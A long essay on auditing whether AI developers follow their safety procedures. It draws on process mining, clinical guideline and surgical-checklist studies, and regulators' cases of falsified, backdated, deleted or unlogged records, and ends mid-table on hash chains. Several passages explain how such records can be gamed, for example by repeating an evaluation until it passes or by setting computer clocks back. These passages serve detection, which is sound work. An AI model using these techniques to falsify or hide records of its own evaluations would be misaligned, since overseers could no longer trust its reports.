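With fewer items to check, an auditor can examine each one more closely. In 50 hours, an auditor can spend 18 seconds on each of 10,000 order lines or five hours on each of ten model releases. Five hours is long enough to read the evaluation's output, confirm that the tested checkpoint is the one that was released, and ask the person who approved the release what they had read.

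A clean record also proves less when there are few releases. A developer with a 10 per cent chance of breaking its procedure on each release would have a 35 per cent chance of ten clean releases in a row (0.9¹⁰). A reviewer of ten releases can report what happened in them, but can't estimate a failure rate as Epsilon's auditors could from thousands of purchases.

Checking every record would matter more for a developer's detailed logs, which could cover many thousands of training jobs and internal uses of a model. Searching those logs might also reveal a release that is missing from the official list and so could not appear in any sample drawn from it.

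### What audit standards require of electronic records

Auditors must consider whether a log is reliable, even when a computer produced it. Jans and Eulerich explain how the international standard on audit evidence, ISA 500, applies to process mining. An auditor who uses information that the company produced must consider whether it is accurate, complete and detailed enough for the purpose. If an expert working for management prepared it, the auditor must also assess that person's competence and objectivity.

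According to Jans and Eulerich, external auditors can build on an internal audit team's process mining only if they know where the data came from, which filters the team applied, how it treated unfinished cases, and whether there is an unmodified record of the analysis. They can also extract the data and run the analysis themselves, but it is debatable whether the standard entitles them to full access to a client's systems. Without full access, they have to submit a detailed data request, which requires knowing the systems well. Outside reviewers would find such a request harder to write if an AI developer had built many of its systems itself.

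In June 2024, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, amended its standards to be more specific about technology-assisted analysis. The amendments emphasise controls over information technology and specify what auditors should consider when investigating items their tests flag. The PCAOB wants to reduce the risk that auditors who use this kind of analysis will sign a report without enough evidence.

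The amendments apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, according to the Federal Register. For companies that use the calendar year, the first affected fiscal year is 2026, so most of the first full audits under the new rules will finish in early 2027. It is too early to know whether the amendments improve anything.

One new paragraph, numbered .10A, requires auditors to evaluate the reliability of electronic information that a company received from outside and then gave to them, such as a customer's order. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, wrote to the PCAOB in July 2025 that some of its members were worried about their ability to comply (CAQ, 2025). The PCAOB issued a policy statement in September and illustrative examples in October (WICPA, *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments*, 2025).

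These standards cover financial statements, so they don't bind anyone who reviews an AI developer's safety practices, but a reviewer could still borrow from them. If a developer hands over an outside evaluator's results or a cloud provider's usage records, the reviewer should ask whether the developer could have changed them. The reviewer could avoid that question by getting them directly from the evaluator or cloud provider.

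### How far accounting resembles AI development

Businesses need the records in their accounting systems, an advantage that has little to do with process mining. Receiving goods increases the company's assets, booking the invoice creates a debt to the supplier, and the payment clears that debt. If somebody leaves out a step, the books may not balance or the supplier may complain. Even Vienna's unauthorised purchases appeared in the log, because someone had to pay for them.

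Skipping a safety evaluation has no such consequence, because the model works just as well without one and no supplier is waiting to be paid. A researcher may be able to test a checkpoint outside the official system and discuss the results in a chat, so that the event log has no record of the test. An outside evaluator would keep its own copy of the results, as a supplier keeps a copy of an invoice, but many tests are run entirely within the company.

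People get around business software too, so the contrast isn't absolute. At Epsilon, an employee could switch off the setting that required a record of delivery before payment. Van der Aalst's *Process Mining* notes that it is not unusual for only 40 per cent of the recorded events in a business process to fit the official model. Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi write that companies often turn off some logging to save computing power.

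Financial audits also tolerate small errors, because they aim to give reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material (significant) misstatement. Twenty-one purchases in which the wrong person recorded the delivery might make no noticeable difference to a large bank's accounts, but a single unapproved AI release could matter a great deal.

Financial auditors also have legal backing, since companies above a certain size must have their accounts audited. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI receives less rigorous outside scrutiny than corporate financial statements do. They note that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors under carefully controlled terms, and argue that AI developers could make similar arrangements.

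A release pipeline that blocks unapproved models would give a developer's records the same advantage as accounting records. Staff would have to create the records to release a model, just as they have to enter a supplier's invoice in the system before the company pays it. The developer would have to enforce this in software, which Epsilon failed to do for its rule on deliveries. The pipeline still wouldn't cover internal use where staff can load a model's weights directly.

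## Clinical studies that compare the record with what was done

A release pipeline that blocks any model without a recorded approval ensures that a record exists, but not that anyone did the work behind it. Hospital studies provide evidence on this problem that is mostly missing in finance. Clinical guidelines, like safety frameworks, state which steps staff should take, in what order and how soon, and hospital systems log much of the care that follows. Some researchers have compared those logs with the guidelines. Others have watched staff in operating rooms and compared what they saw with what the hospital recorded or reported.

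### Treatment that departs from the guideline

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and some guidelines call for antibiotics within an hour. Bakhshi, Hassannayebi and Sadeghi (2023), in *Optimizing Sepsis Care through Heuristics Methods in Process Mining*, checked the records of 1,050 patients with suspected sepsis at a Dutch hospital against this rule. Staff missed the deadline in almost 58 per cent of cases, and patients waited 1.77 hours on average. Staff broke a second rule, which required them to measure lactic acid within three hours, in about 1.2 per cent of cases.

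Yet the log had an average fitness of 97.8 per cent against the researchers' model of the whole process. The model describes how patients move between the emergency department, the wards and discharge, but not how quickly, so late antibiotics presumably didn't lower the score.

The 58 per cent doesn't measure bad care either. Nurses and doctors entered the times by hand, and some entries put the antibiotics before the triage form or a full day after it. Some patients also lacked clear symptoms of sepsis, and Bakhshi and colleagues suggest the one-hour rule may be too strict. They don't say how many of the late cases each explanation accounts for.

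Lateness of this kind is common. *Early diagnosis of sepsis in emergency departments* followed 1,559 patients with infections in 24 Norwegian emergency departments, where only 25.4 per cent got antibiotics within an hour. Of the patients treated within an hour, 13.6 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 5.9 per cent of those who got antibiotics after two to three hours, most likely because staff treated the sickest patients first. Judging the rule by these raw death rates would therefore make following it look dangerous.

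Cancer treatment provides a clearer case of deliberate deviation. *A process mining approach for clinical guidelines compliance* (Savino, Chiloiro and colleagues, 2023) compared the treatment of 453 rectal cancer patients at a hospital in Rome with European guidelines. Only 40 patients (9 per cent) received treatment that followed the guidelines throughout.

| Risk group | Patients | Conforming |
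|---|---|---|
| Early | 46 | 11 (24%) |
| Intermediate | 110 | 20 (18%) |
| Locally advanced | 63 | 5 (8%) |
| Advanced | 234 | 4 (2%) |

Most of the hospital's departures from the guidelines were deliberate. The guidelines prescribe a total dose of 45 to 54 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) for a long course of radiotherapy, while the hospital's own protocols allowed up to 55. Doctors also considered adding oxaliplatin, a drug the guidelines did not include for that course, to the chemotherapy of high-risk patients. The check was pass or fail, so a patient who received one gray too many got the same result as a patient who missed a whole stage of treatment.

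A doctor in Rome could therefore follow the hospital's written protocol and still violate the European guidelines. An auditor of an AI developer could face the same conflict if the safety team worked from an internal procedure that differed from the published framework. Savino and colleagues could explain the deviations because they worked at the hospital, but this also means their explanations were not independent. They name the main reasons but don't say how many patients each one applied to, and they left the effect on survival for later work.

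A log can also score well when most patients drop out of the procedure. Rinner, Helm and colleagues (2018), in *Process Mining and Conformance Checking of Long Running Processes*, studied 1,023 patients in Vienna who were supposed to have regular check-ups for ten years after surgeons removed a melanoma. The hospital lost track of 665 of them (65 per cent), though some may have moved to another clinic. The average fitness score was 98.4 per cent. In the most common trace, which scored 98.8 per cent, 148 patients attended one follow-up visit and never returned.

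The penalties explain this score. The researchers set a penalty of 1 for a missing event and 20 for an unexpected one, because the program's default settings treated a visit after a long gap as an error. They set the penalty for the event "lost to follow-up" at 0. A patient who dropped out therefore lost only 1 point, because the trace had no record of the patient still being in follow-up at the end. The other four events in the trace count for 20 points each, which brings the worst possible penalty to a little over 80. Losing 1 point out of 83 gives a score of 98.8 per cent. Each setting was reasonable for the researchers' purpose, but a hospital manager who saw only the average would think that nearly everyone was attending.

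Rinner and colleagues also compared fitness with survival. Among 246 patients who stayed in follow-up for more than two years, the third with the highest fitness had a five-year survival rate about 5 per cent higher than the third with the lowest. When the researchers added patients with shorter follow-up, the effect reversed. Many of the added patients had short traces because they died early, which gave them fewer chances to miss a visit. Comparing records with outcomes could mislead in a similar way at an AI developer that tests its most dangerous models most thoroughly, since the models with the best records might then cause the most incidents.

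Some guideline statements can't be checked because the database lacks the necessary data. Grüger, Geyer and colleagues (2022), in *Declarative Guideline Conformance Checking of Clinical Treatments*, randomly selected 39 statements from two chapters of the German melanoma guideline. Five were optional, and nine needed data that the hospital's database lacked, such as structured information about uncertainties and suspicions. Doctors and computer scientists turned the other 25 into rules. In a test on five patients, 21 of 47 checks failed. Grüger and colleagues consider the resulting score "not very meaningful" because it ignores how serious each deviation was. Suspicions also matter in AI safety frameworks. For example, OpenAI's concern about Astra began with a finding that the company could not rule out a dangerous capability.

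The doctors on this project also wrote a suitable correction for each rule in advance. Ordinary trace alignment selects the correction with the lowest penalty, and Grüger and colleagues point out that this could mean deleting a patient's disease from the record. The equivalent at an AI developer would be lowering a model's recorded capability level so that its release conformed without the safeguards.

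Many other deviations turn out to be clerical. *Improving Hospital Process Management through Process Mining* (2026) checked the care of COVID-19 patients and found high adherence to the core clinical rules, such as triage before discharge from the emergency room. Most of the deviations were missing emergency-room visits, duplicate entries and events out of order. Staff sometimes seemed to have monitored a patient minutes before the patient arrived, but the researchers had filled in an estimated arrival time. Such errors were more common in stays of less than four hours, where a shift of a few minutes can reverse the order of two events. The researchers corrected the timestamps before the analysis. An auditor who corrects timestamps should also keep the originals, since a correction could erase a real violation.

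There is no good estimate of how many deviations are justified. Hoang (2026), in *Data-Driven Guideline Adherence in Data Representation and Compliance Measurement*, reviewed 24 studies, 14 of which measured adherence. The methods could detect deviations automatically, but whether the deviations were warranted remained "largely unresolved". Most of the methods left out the patient's other illnesses, the urgency of the case and the doctor's reasons. None of the studies described above reports what share of deviations clinicians judged justified.

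*Are we ready for conformance checking in healthcare?* (2022) covers 20 years of criteria for measuring adherence to guidelines, and *Clinical and operational insights from data-driven care pathway mapping* found that conformance analysis was the most common supplementary technique in the publications it collected. Most of this research has focused on finding deviations, perhaps because a doctor has to read the file to judge them.

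Some of the studies in Hoang's review weighted some deviations more heavily than others. One index gave missing documentation the lowest weight of its five indicators. That may suit a hospital, where patients often receive care that nobody records. A missing evaluation record at an AI developer deserves more weight, since it may be the only sign that nobody tested the model.

A deviation in a log is therefore a reason to ask questions, and a low conformance rate alone doesn't show that a developer was careless. The questions are easier to answer if staff recorded their reasons when they departed from the procedure. A reason written that day is also more credible than one written a year later by someone who knows what the auditor found.

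### Boxes ticked before the work

The surgical safety checklist has the opposite problem, because its records can look perfect even when the care was not. The World Health Organization (WHO) launched the checklist in 2008. A surgical team goes through it in three stages: before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room (Tartaglia and Matos, 2022, *Surgical safety checklist*). Hospitals often call the second stage the time-out and the third the sign-out or debrief.

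For *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* (2024), Facey, Baxter and colleagues observed 51 operations at a large teaching hospital in Ontario and interviewed nurses as they filled in the electronic form. While the team was still putting a patient to sleep, one nurse showed a researcher a form with every box already ticked. The nurses agreed that "we never do debriefs", and the observers rarely saw one, but the debrief boxes were always ticked on the forms that nurses showed them.

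The nurses had practical reasons for ticking early. The hospital had to report the percentage of operations in which teams used the checklist, the province considered that figure in funding decisions, and nobody audited it. An empty box produced an error report, sometimes three weeks later, for the nurse who had finished the chart, who might not have been in the room for that step. Asking a surgeon whether the step had happened could lead to an unpleasant exchange. The form allowed "no", but most nurses didn't see that as a real option, and some believed they couldn't complete the chart without answering "yes".

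A tick is evidence only if staff are less likely to tick the box when the team skipped the step. Let q be the share of operations in which the team does the step, a the chance of a tick when it does, and b the chance of a tick when it doesn't. The probability that the team did a ticked step is

qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

Suppose teams do the step in half of all operations. If nurses always tick the box, a and b are both 1 and the probability that a ticked step was done is 50 per cent, so an auditor learns nothing from the tick. If nurses ticked the box for every completed step but only 10 per cent of skipped ones, the probability would be about 91 per cent. A form that staff can't complete without a "yes" pushes b towards 1, and the log then shows 100 per cent compliance however often teams do the step.

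Other studies have observed many more operations, but they mostly compare what observers saw with a hospital's general account of its practice, not with each operation's chart. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) reports 854 observations at ten hospitals in a state where hospitals had reported that using the checklist was standard practice. Teams at all ten did poorly on several items, including discussing the expected blood loss and the anaesthetist's concerns. Only 71 per cent of observers reported that physicians took an active part.

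Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, found poor adherence to individual checklist items at a children's hospital and attributed it to how the hospital had introduced the checklist. *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist* covers 873 operations at a hospital where staff used the checklist at an acceptable rate but often missed some of its 14 pre-incision checkpoints.

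| Study | What observers watched | What the hospital recorded or reported | What observers saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facey and colleagues | 51 operations, one hospital | Debrief boxes always ticked | Debriefs rarely took place |
| Biffl and colleagues | 854 observations, ten hospitals | Checklist use was standard practice | Poor compliance on several items everywhere |
| *Multifaceted interventions* | 873 operations, one hospital | Acceptable rate of use | Poor adherence to the full set of checkpoints |

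In the 13 studies of compliance covered by a systematic review, *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, teams started the checklist in more than 90 per cent of operations but performed the sign-out less than half the time. A hospital that logged only the start of the checklist would have an excellent record despite the missed sign-outs, and an AI developer could have the same problem if it logged only the start of each evaluation.

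People may also take more care than usual when they know someone is watching. *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist* (Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues, 2019), a study at University Hospital Basel, combined observation with interviews in which operating-room staff described how well they followed the checklist. Interviews depend on staff being candid. Direct observation is still better evidence than a ticked box, but it probably overstates ordinary compliance.

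ECRI (2014), a patient-safety organisation, summarises what appears to be the study of 873 operations, and reports that adherence to the checklist rose from 30 to 96 per cent of operations over two years. Staff had helped adapt the checklist to their hospital, and managers had made clear what they expected and who should lead it. Previously, managers had expected the surgeon to lead the checklist but had never specified the surgeon's role.

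Facey and colleagues suggest putting each stage of the checklist on its own page, so that nurses can record it when it happens. They also suggest dropping the requirements that nurses chart the checklist and that hospitals report compliance. Hospitals might lose little by this, since the compliance figures are so uninformative. If an AI developer dropped its equivalent requirements, outside reviewers would have no record to check, so the first suggestion suits developers better.

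The time of each tick could also reveal the practice. If the chart shows that a nurse ticked the debrief before the first incision, the tick can't be a record of the debrief. A program could apply the same test at an AI developer by looking for release forms where someone ticked "evaluation results reviewed" before the evaluation finished. This would catch people who tick early for convenience, but not someone who waits until the evaluation is over and then ticks the box without reading the results.

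### Source checks in clinical trials

In clinical trials, research staff enter each patient's results in a case report form, and a monitor working for the sponsor routinely compares the entries with the original documents, such as the patient's medical record. This is called source data verification. According to *An evaluation of risk-based monitoring in pragmatic trials*, monitors used to visit each site many times and verify up to 100 per cent of the data.

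Verification catches copying errors and can expose invented results that have no source document. But it only compares one record with another, so a monitor would find no discrepancy if a nurse charted an examination that nobody performed and a colleague copied the entry into the case report form.

The rules on electronic records have the same limit. In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11 requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that record the date and time whenever someone creates, changes or deletes an electronic record, and changes must not hide earlier entries. Under the current international guideline on good clinical practice, ICH E6(R3), from January 2025, trial staff should not disable audit trails, and sponsors should have procedures for reviewing them. Such an audit trail would show when the Ontario nurses ticked their boxes and which accounts they used, but not whether the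 surgical team had held a debrief.

Regulators have moved away from checking everything. *Monitoring in practice* traces the change to publications by US and European regulators in 2013 and to the 2016 version of the international guideline, which told sponsors to develop a "systematic, prioritized, risk-based approach". Monitors focus on the data and sites where errors would matter most, and do some of the work centrally by looking for odd patterns across all sites' data. The 2025 version of the guideline keeps this approach.

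There is less evidence for the change than one might expect. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* describes an emerging consensus that full verification is an inefficient way to find discrepancies, but the monitors in that study, who worked under a risk-based scheme, feared that their limited visits would miss systematic errors and even serious violations of patients' rights. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* looked for an absolute measure of how accurate verification is and found none. Without one, a sponsor can't tell how many errors full verification misses, or how many more partial verification would miss.

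I-SPY COVID, a trial of COVID-19 treatments, allowed a partial comparison. Because of the pandemic, monitors made no site visits while the trial enrolled patients, from July 2020 to May 2022. From April 2021, an experienced coordinator instead helped staff at each new site enter data for their first five patients. A federal funder later asked for extensive verification, which monitors carried out after all treatment arms had closed. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* concludes what its title states. Good data entry from the start may therefore be worth more than a large check at the end, though the evidence is an exploratory analysis of one trial.

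*The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012) compared full verification with none, looking at how many entries verification corrected and whether it changed the estimated treatment effects. The change in estimated effects is the right test for a trial, because random errors that affect both groups of patients equally may hardly change the comparison between them. An AI developer can't rely on errors averaging out this way, because one wrong score for a dangerous capability in its safety report could decide whether the developer releases the model.

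A reviewer could use the monitor's method to trace each important figure in a safety report to the evaluation service's own output. For thousands of training jobs, it would be more practical to run central checks like those trial sponsors use, then look more closely at the teams or clusters whose records seem unusual.

### Which AI development steps depend on a tick

How much these problems affect an AI developer depends on which records its computers create automatically as work is done and which a person has to enter. The table applies this distinction to the invented five-step procedure. It assumes that the developer runs all its training, testing and releases through shared services, though some developers might not.

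| Step | What a computer can record | What a person has to state |
|---|---|---|
| Register training run (T) | When the job started, how much computing power it used, which checkpoints it saved | What the run was for |
| Run evaluation (E) | Which checkpoint, how many attempts, what scores | Whether the test was demanding enough |
| File safety report (S) | When someone uploaded the file, and its contents | Whether the report leaves out anything important |
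| Obtain approval (A) | Which account approved, and when | Whether the approver read and understood the report |
| Deploy (D) | Which weights and classifiers are running | Whether the release stays within what the approver agreed to |

The entries in the middle column are less prone to errors from haste or habit. A scheduler records a training job automatically when it starts the job, so the entry doesn't depend on a person who may be rushing to meet a deadline or trying to please a manager. Someone can still configure the scheduler badly, run a job elsewhere or alter the record.

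When an authorised manager clicks "approve", the click is itself the approval, so it can't be false in the way that a nurse's tick for "debrief done" can. The nurse is reporting something that other people were supposed to do. Logs are therefore fairly solid evidence of whether a developer followed the rule "no deployment before approval", provided that the manager used the account personally. A box on the same form that reads "I have reviewed the evaluation results" is a report like the nurse's. If the pipeline won't proceed until the box is ticked, every release will have a tick, whether or not the manager reviewed the results.

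A developer could support such statements with automatic records. If the document store shows that the approver never opened the safety report, the tick is doubtful, although the approver may have read a copy elsewhere. If it shows that the report was open for an hour, the approver may have read it carefully or left it open without reading it.

The form should also accept "not done" as an answer, include a space for the reason, and send the case to someone with the authority to stop the release. The person who did the step should fill in that part of the form, because a junior engineer who has to vouch for a senior colleague's review is in much the same position as the Ontario nurses. Reviewers could sit in on a few release meetings and compare what they see with the records, as the observers did in operating rooms.

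## Cases of falsified, backdated and missing records

The Ontario nurses ticked boxes early mostly to finish their charts. Regulators in finance and drug manufacturing have also dealt with people who falsified records to get past an inspection or hide a bad test result. A record can fail in five ways: nobody makes it, somebody falsifies it at the time, somebody changes it later, somebody deletes it, or the logging system is off. Regulators have documented cases of all five and how they discovered them.

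### Never recorded: messages on private phones

US financial regulators require the firms they oversee to keep business messages and hand them over promptly on request. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2021), which regulates derivatives, found that JPMorgan employees had used personal texts and WhatsApp for business since at least July 2015, and that the bank kept none of these messages. Bank policy prohibited the practice, but some of the supervisors responsible for enforcing the policy did it too. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures and Agrees to Pay $125 Million* (2021), the problem was firm-wide and nobody inside the bank was hiding it. The bank was fined $125 million by the SEC and $75 million by the CFTC.

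The CFTC discovered by accident that JPMorgan traders had been using texts and WhatsApp. It had subpoenaed messages while investigating some of the bank's trading, and a third party then supplied communications that revealed the practice, including some messages the subpoenas covered. When CFTC staff raised this, the bank said it already knew the practice was widespread.

Conformance checking would have found nothing missing from the bank's archive, because no other record there showed that a trader had sent a WhatsApp message. An AI developer's release log would also look normal if its managers agreed by private text to ignore a worrying test result.

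Records can also exist without reaching the program that checks them. InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan to pay $100M for client order monitoring fails* (2024) describes how the bank's trade surveillance left out billions of client orders between 2014 and 2021. Staff discovered the gap while adding a new exchange. Similarly, if an AI developer forgot to connect a new training cluster to its compliance system, the nightly check would report no violations on that cluster even if some had occurred.

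### Recorded falsely at the time: samples nobody took

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires drug makers' laboratory records to include complete data from all tests needed to show that a product meets its specifications. The FDA's *Laboratorios Jaloma SA de CV* (2026), a warning letter to a Mexican maker of over-the-counter drugs, reports that a microbiologist documented collecting routine samples that nobody took, and admitted this when investigators asked. *FDA warns drugmakers for GMP and BIMO violations, records refusal* (Eglovitch, 2026) adds that the FDA had placed all drugs from the factory on an import alert in April, which allows officials to hold them at the border.

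This is the hardest failure for conformance checking to detect because the false entry, like an invented approval in a release log, matches the procedure exactly. An investigator probably couldn't tell from the records alone how long the practice had gone on, since the false entries would look like the true ones.

A physical check can sometimes reveal a false entry. In July 2025, staff making an informal check at a testing laboratory in Hyderabad, India, couldn't find sample plates that were listed in a logbook as being in an incubator. According to the FDA's *Tentamus India Private Limited* (2026), they noted the discrepancy on an unofficial form, and it was never entered in the system for tracking such problems.

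### Changed later: audit files completed for the inspectors

Auditors must keep working papers that show what they checked. Under the rules of the PCAOB, which oversees them, auditors had 45 days after issuing a report to assemble the final file. Anything they added later had to carry the date, the preparer's name and the reason for the addition. The SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Kabani & Company, Inc* (2017) describes how a Los Angeles accounting firm broke this rule in 2008, after the PCAOB announced an inspection. For about two months, staff filled gaps in old audit files, which they called "PCAOB Cleanup" in emails. They gave the inspectors three of these files in October without mentioning the changes.

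The PCAOB learned of the cleanup about a year later from Rehan Saeed, a reviewer who had worked on it and then left the firm. He handed over a thumb drive with earlier copies of two of the files. One copy held 158 documents, while the version the firm later produced held 1,104. Saeed was a flawed witness, because he had backdated reviews himself and the PCAOB barred him too, but the copies and emails supported his account.

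Investigators then examined the files' metadata, which records when each document was created and last modified. They found 156 documents that staff had created or modified after the deadlines. Of these, 92 appeared to have been last modified before they were created, which is impossible. The PCAOB's expert concluded that someone had set a computer's clock back, opened the documents, made trivial changes such as adding a blank line, and saved them with dates before the deadlines.

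What a conformance check would have found depends on which dates it used:

| Rule | Late documents flagged, out of 156 |
|---|---|
| Last modification must be before the deadline | 64 |
| No document may be modified before it is created | 92 |
| Creation and last modification must both be before the deadline | 156 |

A check that relied on the sign-off dates would have done worse, because auditors entered those by hand. In one file, every sign-off was dated June 10, 2008, two days before the audit report. Fax marks on ten confirmation letters showed that the firm hadn't received them until after June 13. The rule "no review before the evidence arrives" would have caught this, but only if the log included the arrival dates.

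The PCAOB revoked the firm's registration, barred three of its accountants and fined them a total of $155,000. The SEC upheld the sanctions in March 2017, more than eight years after the inspection.

Large firms have had the same problem. CPA Ontario (2023), which regulates accountants in the province, reports that Deloitte auditors changed their computer clocks between November 2016 and May 2018 to backdate more than 930 working papers in at least 39 audits. Going Concern's *Deloitte Canada Fined $350,000 By the PCAOB For Fudging Audit Workpapers* explains that some auditors also replaced sign-offs so that the reviewer's date came after the preparer's. A check that each paper was prepared before it was reviewed would have passed every paper they altered this way.

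Deloitte found out about the backdating because one of its auditors complained to senior staff in February 2018. The next month it began removing employees' ability to change their computer clocks, and it later reported itself to regulators. It paid C$1.59 million in fines and costs in Ontario, on top of the PCAOB's fine. Canada's audit regulator, CPAB (2021), found that staff in the firm's national office had known that users could override the software's date controls. An AI developer that takes timestamps from employees' own machines would have the same weakness.

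Cruder alterations are easy to catch. CPA Practice Advisor's *Three Accounting Firms Got in Trouble for Breaking PCAOB Rules* describes a firm, Goldman & Co., that had to complete a file by May 14, 2023. After the PCAOB announced an inspection on May 31, staff changed 28 working papers and added four between June 6 and June 22. A rule that flags any change after the deadline would catch all 32, as long as the software kept the true dates. Compliance Chief 360's *PCAOB Hits Audit Partner with Record $150,000 Penalty* reports that inspectors pointed out suspicious modification dates to Jonathan Taylor, a New York audit partner, who continued to deny that anyone had improperly altered the papers. The PCAOB (2022) found that he had added or modified about 80 of them. He had also told inspectors that colleagues had carried out required reviews when he knew they hadn't, which the dates in the files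 would not have revealed.

King & Spalding's *PCAOB Sanctions Firm and Three Partners for Attempting to Deceive Inspection Staff* (2024) describes another New York firm whose staff backdated sign-offs and changed their computer clocks after learning of inspections in 2020 and 2022.

### Deleted: test results in the recycle bin

FDA investigators who visited an Illinois drug manufacturer in October 2025 found deleted test sequences in a laboratory computer's recycle bin. *Ava Inc* (2026), the warning letter the FDA issued the following April, reports that laboratory staff shared a username and password on equipment for impurity testing. Analysts also had administrator rights, so they could change or delete data. When people share a login, a log can't show which of them did something, so it can't be used to check that duties were separated.

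Analysts also made "trial injections", in which they ran a sample through an instrument before the official test. In one case, a trial result fell outside the permitted range. The analyst ran a second trial, then repeated the test from a different position in the machine and got a result within the range. The laboratory reported only the passing result and did not investigate the failures. The system's activity log recorded trial runs from October 2023 to October 2025.

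A conformance check on the official results would have shown only one test, which passed. Comparing the activity log with the reported results would have exposed the extra runs, but the checker would also have needed to apply the FDA's rules, not just the company's procedure. For one type of instrument, the company's written procedure required a trial injection and excluded it from the raw data. Staff who followed that procedure broke the FDA's rules but would have passed a check against the procedure.

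Repeated testing matters at an AI developer for the same reason. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20 per cent chance of looking safe in any one evaluation, and that the runs are independent. If staff may run the evaluation up to three times and report only a favourable result, the chance that they get one is

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

The chance of a false reassurance has risen from 20 per cent to about 49 per cent. Trace alignment would flag the repeats only if nobody had deleted them from the log.

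The FDA declared Ava's drugs "adulterated", a legal term that here means the company's manufacturing controls fell short. It did not fine the company, but told it to commission an independent review of five years of trial injections.

At the Hyderabad laboratory, the FDA's investigator saw staff trying to remove two large garbage bags containing torn-up analytical records as the inspection began. On the same day, the investigator watched a manager sign a record and backdate it by five months.

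A log that records deletions is of little use if nobody reads it. ECA Academy's *Comprehensive Data Manipulation* describes a Czech company, Interpharm Praha, whose audit trail held around 9,000 entries, more than 5,000 of which were deletions, manual adjustments of results and similar actions. Anyone at the company could have seen this in the audit trail before the FDA did.

### Logging off: three years without an audit trail

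Adamson Analytical Laboratories, a California company that tests drugs for manufacturers, was supposed to let only authorised staff change records in its computer systems. According to the FDA's *Adamson Analytical Laboratories, Inc* (2021), its chromatography instruments had no active audit trail from at least April 2018 until February 2021. Nothing recorded who ran each test, when, or why anyone changed a result. On some instruments, analysts could switch the audit trail on and off and delete data.

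The laboratory activated the audit trails on February 16, 2021, and FDA inspectors arrived 20 days later. The agency had cited a similar violation in 2016, under previous owners. It sent another warning letter, with seizure and injunction as possible next steps. The company promised to take administrator rights away from its analysts, but the documents it sent as proof showed that the analysts still had them.

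The letter doesn't accuse anyone of altering a result during those years, but without an audit trail it would be hard to tell whether anyone did.

An auditor who checked only the audit trail would have found no events to examine, and a program that reports only violations would have reported none. But the laboratory was still issuing results, so an auditor could have compared them with the audit trail, using the rule "no result without an audit-trail entry". Every result from those instruments would have broken that rule.

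Such a rule can't distinguish concealment from a fault. At Ava, one instrument's audit trail showed no activity from September 23 to 30, 2025, although the daily usage log showed that staff had tested drugs on it that week. An analyst told investigators that the system often crashed.

### What a check on the company's own log would have caught

| Failure | Case | How it came to light | Would conformance checking have caught it? |
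|---|---|---|---|
| Never recorded | JPMorgan, private messages | A third party's communications | No. Nothing in the archive implied that a message was missing |
| Recorded falsely at the time | Jaloma, samples never taken | Investigators questioned the microbiologist | No. The false entry fitted the procedure |
| Changed later | Kabani, audit files | A former employee's copies, then metadata | Partly. File dates would have shown it, but typed sign-off dates would not |
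| Deleted | Ava, test results | Inspectors searched the laboratory's computers | Only by comparing instrument activity with reported results |
| Logging off | Adamson, no audit trail | Inspectors examined the instruments' settings | Only with a rule that every result needs an audit-trail entry |

A checker can therefore detect missing and late steps as long as they use some other surviving record of the work. An AI developer would often have such records. If someone deleted an unfavourable evaluation, for example, the job scheduler might still show that the evaluation service had used a thousand hours of computing time that day. Technical defences can make deletions and alterations harder to hide, but they don't help when an entry was false from the start, as in the Jaloma case.

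Regulators uncovered all five cases through an outsider's messages, an insider's copies or an inspector in the building, not through a routine check of the company's own log. A reviewer who receives an exported log from an AI developer by email has only that log. Interviews, a confidential reporting channel for employees, and visits to the systems that produce the log would partly make up for this.

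### Only discovered cases can be studied

These cases show how people falsify records, but not how often. They probably overrepresent clumsy attempts. The Kabani documents had modification dates that preceded their creation dates, which exposed the falsification. Someone who had set the clock back before creating the documents would presumably have left consistent dates, and investigators might never have noticed.

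The number of known cases also depends on what regulators choose to pursue. Patterson Belknap's *SEC Enforcement Results for FY 2025* quotes the SEC's count of 95 actions over unrecorded messages since fiscal year 2022, with $2.3 billion in penalties. Under its current leadership, the SEC calls those cases a "misallocation of Commission resources", so it will probably bring fewer of them even if traders' behavior doesn't change. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions against auditors in 2025, down from 51, and its fines halved to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The board had lost its chair that July and was waiting for new leadership, which is a more likely explanation for the drop than auditors suddenly becoming more honest.

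Nobody knows what share of falsified records regulators find. If the SEC caught half of the firms that failed to keep messages, its 95 actions would imply about 190 cases, and if it caught a tenth, about 950.

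## Making logs tamper-evident and finding what they omit

Regulators could show that Kabani's staff had added to old audit files partly because a former employee had kept earlier copies. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable without relying on an insider. Anyone who holds a short code from an earlier date can tell whether the records made before that date have changed since. A reviewer still has to compare the log with outside evidence, such as a data centre's electricity use, to find false entries and events that nobody logged.

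### Hash chains

The short code comes from a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) require that the function be easy to compute and that it be practically impossible to find two different files with the same fingerprint. If someone changes one digit in a safety report, the fingerprint changes, and in practice nobody can write a different report with the original fingerprint.

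In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each record also depends on the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is record number i, H is the hash function and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose a log holds three records, and someone later changes the first from "failed" to "passed". The fingerprints in this table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Record | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
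|---|---|---|
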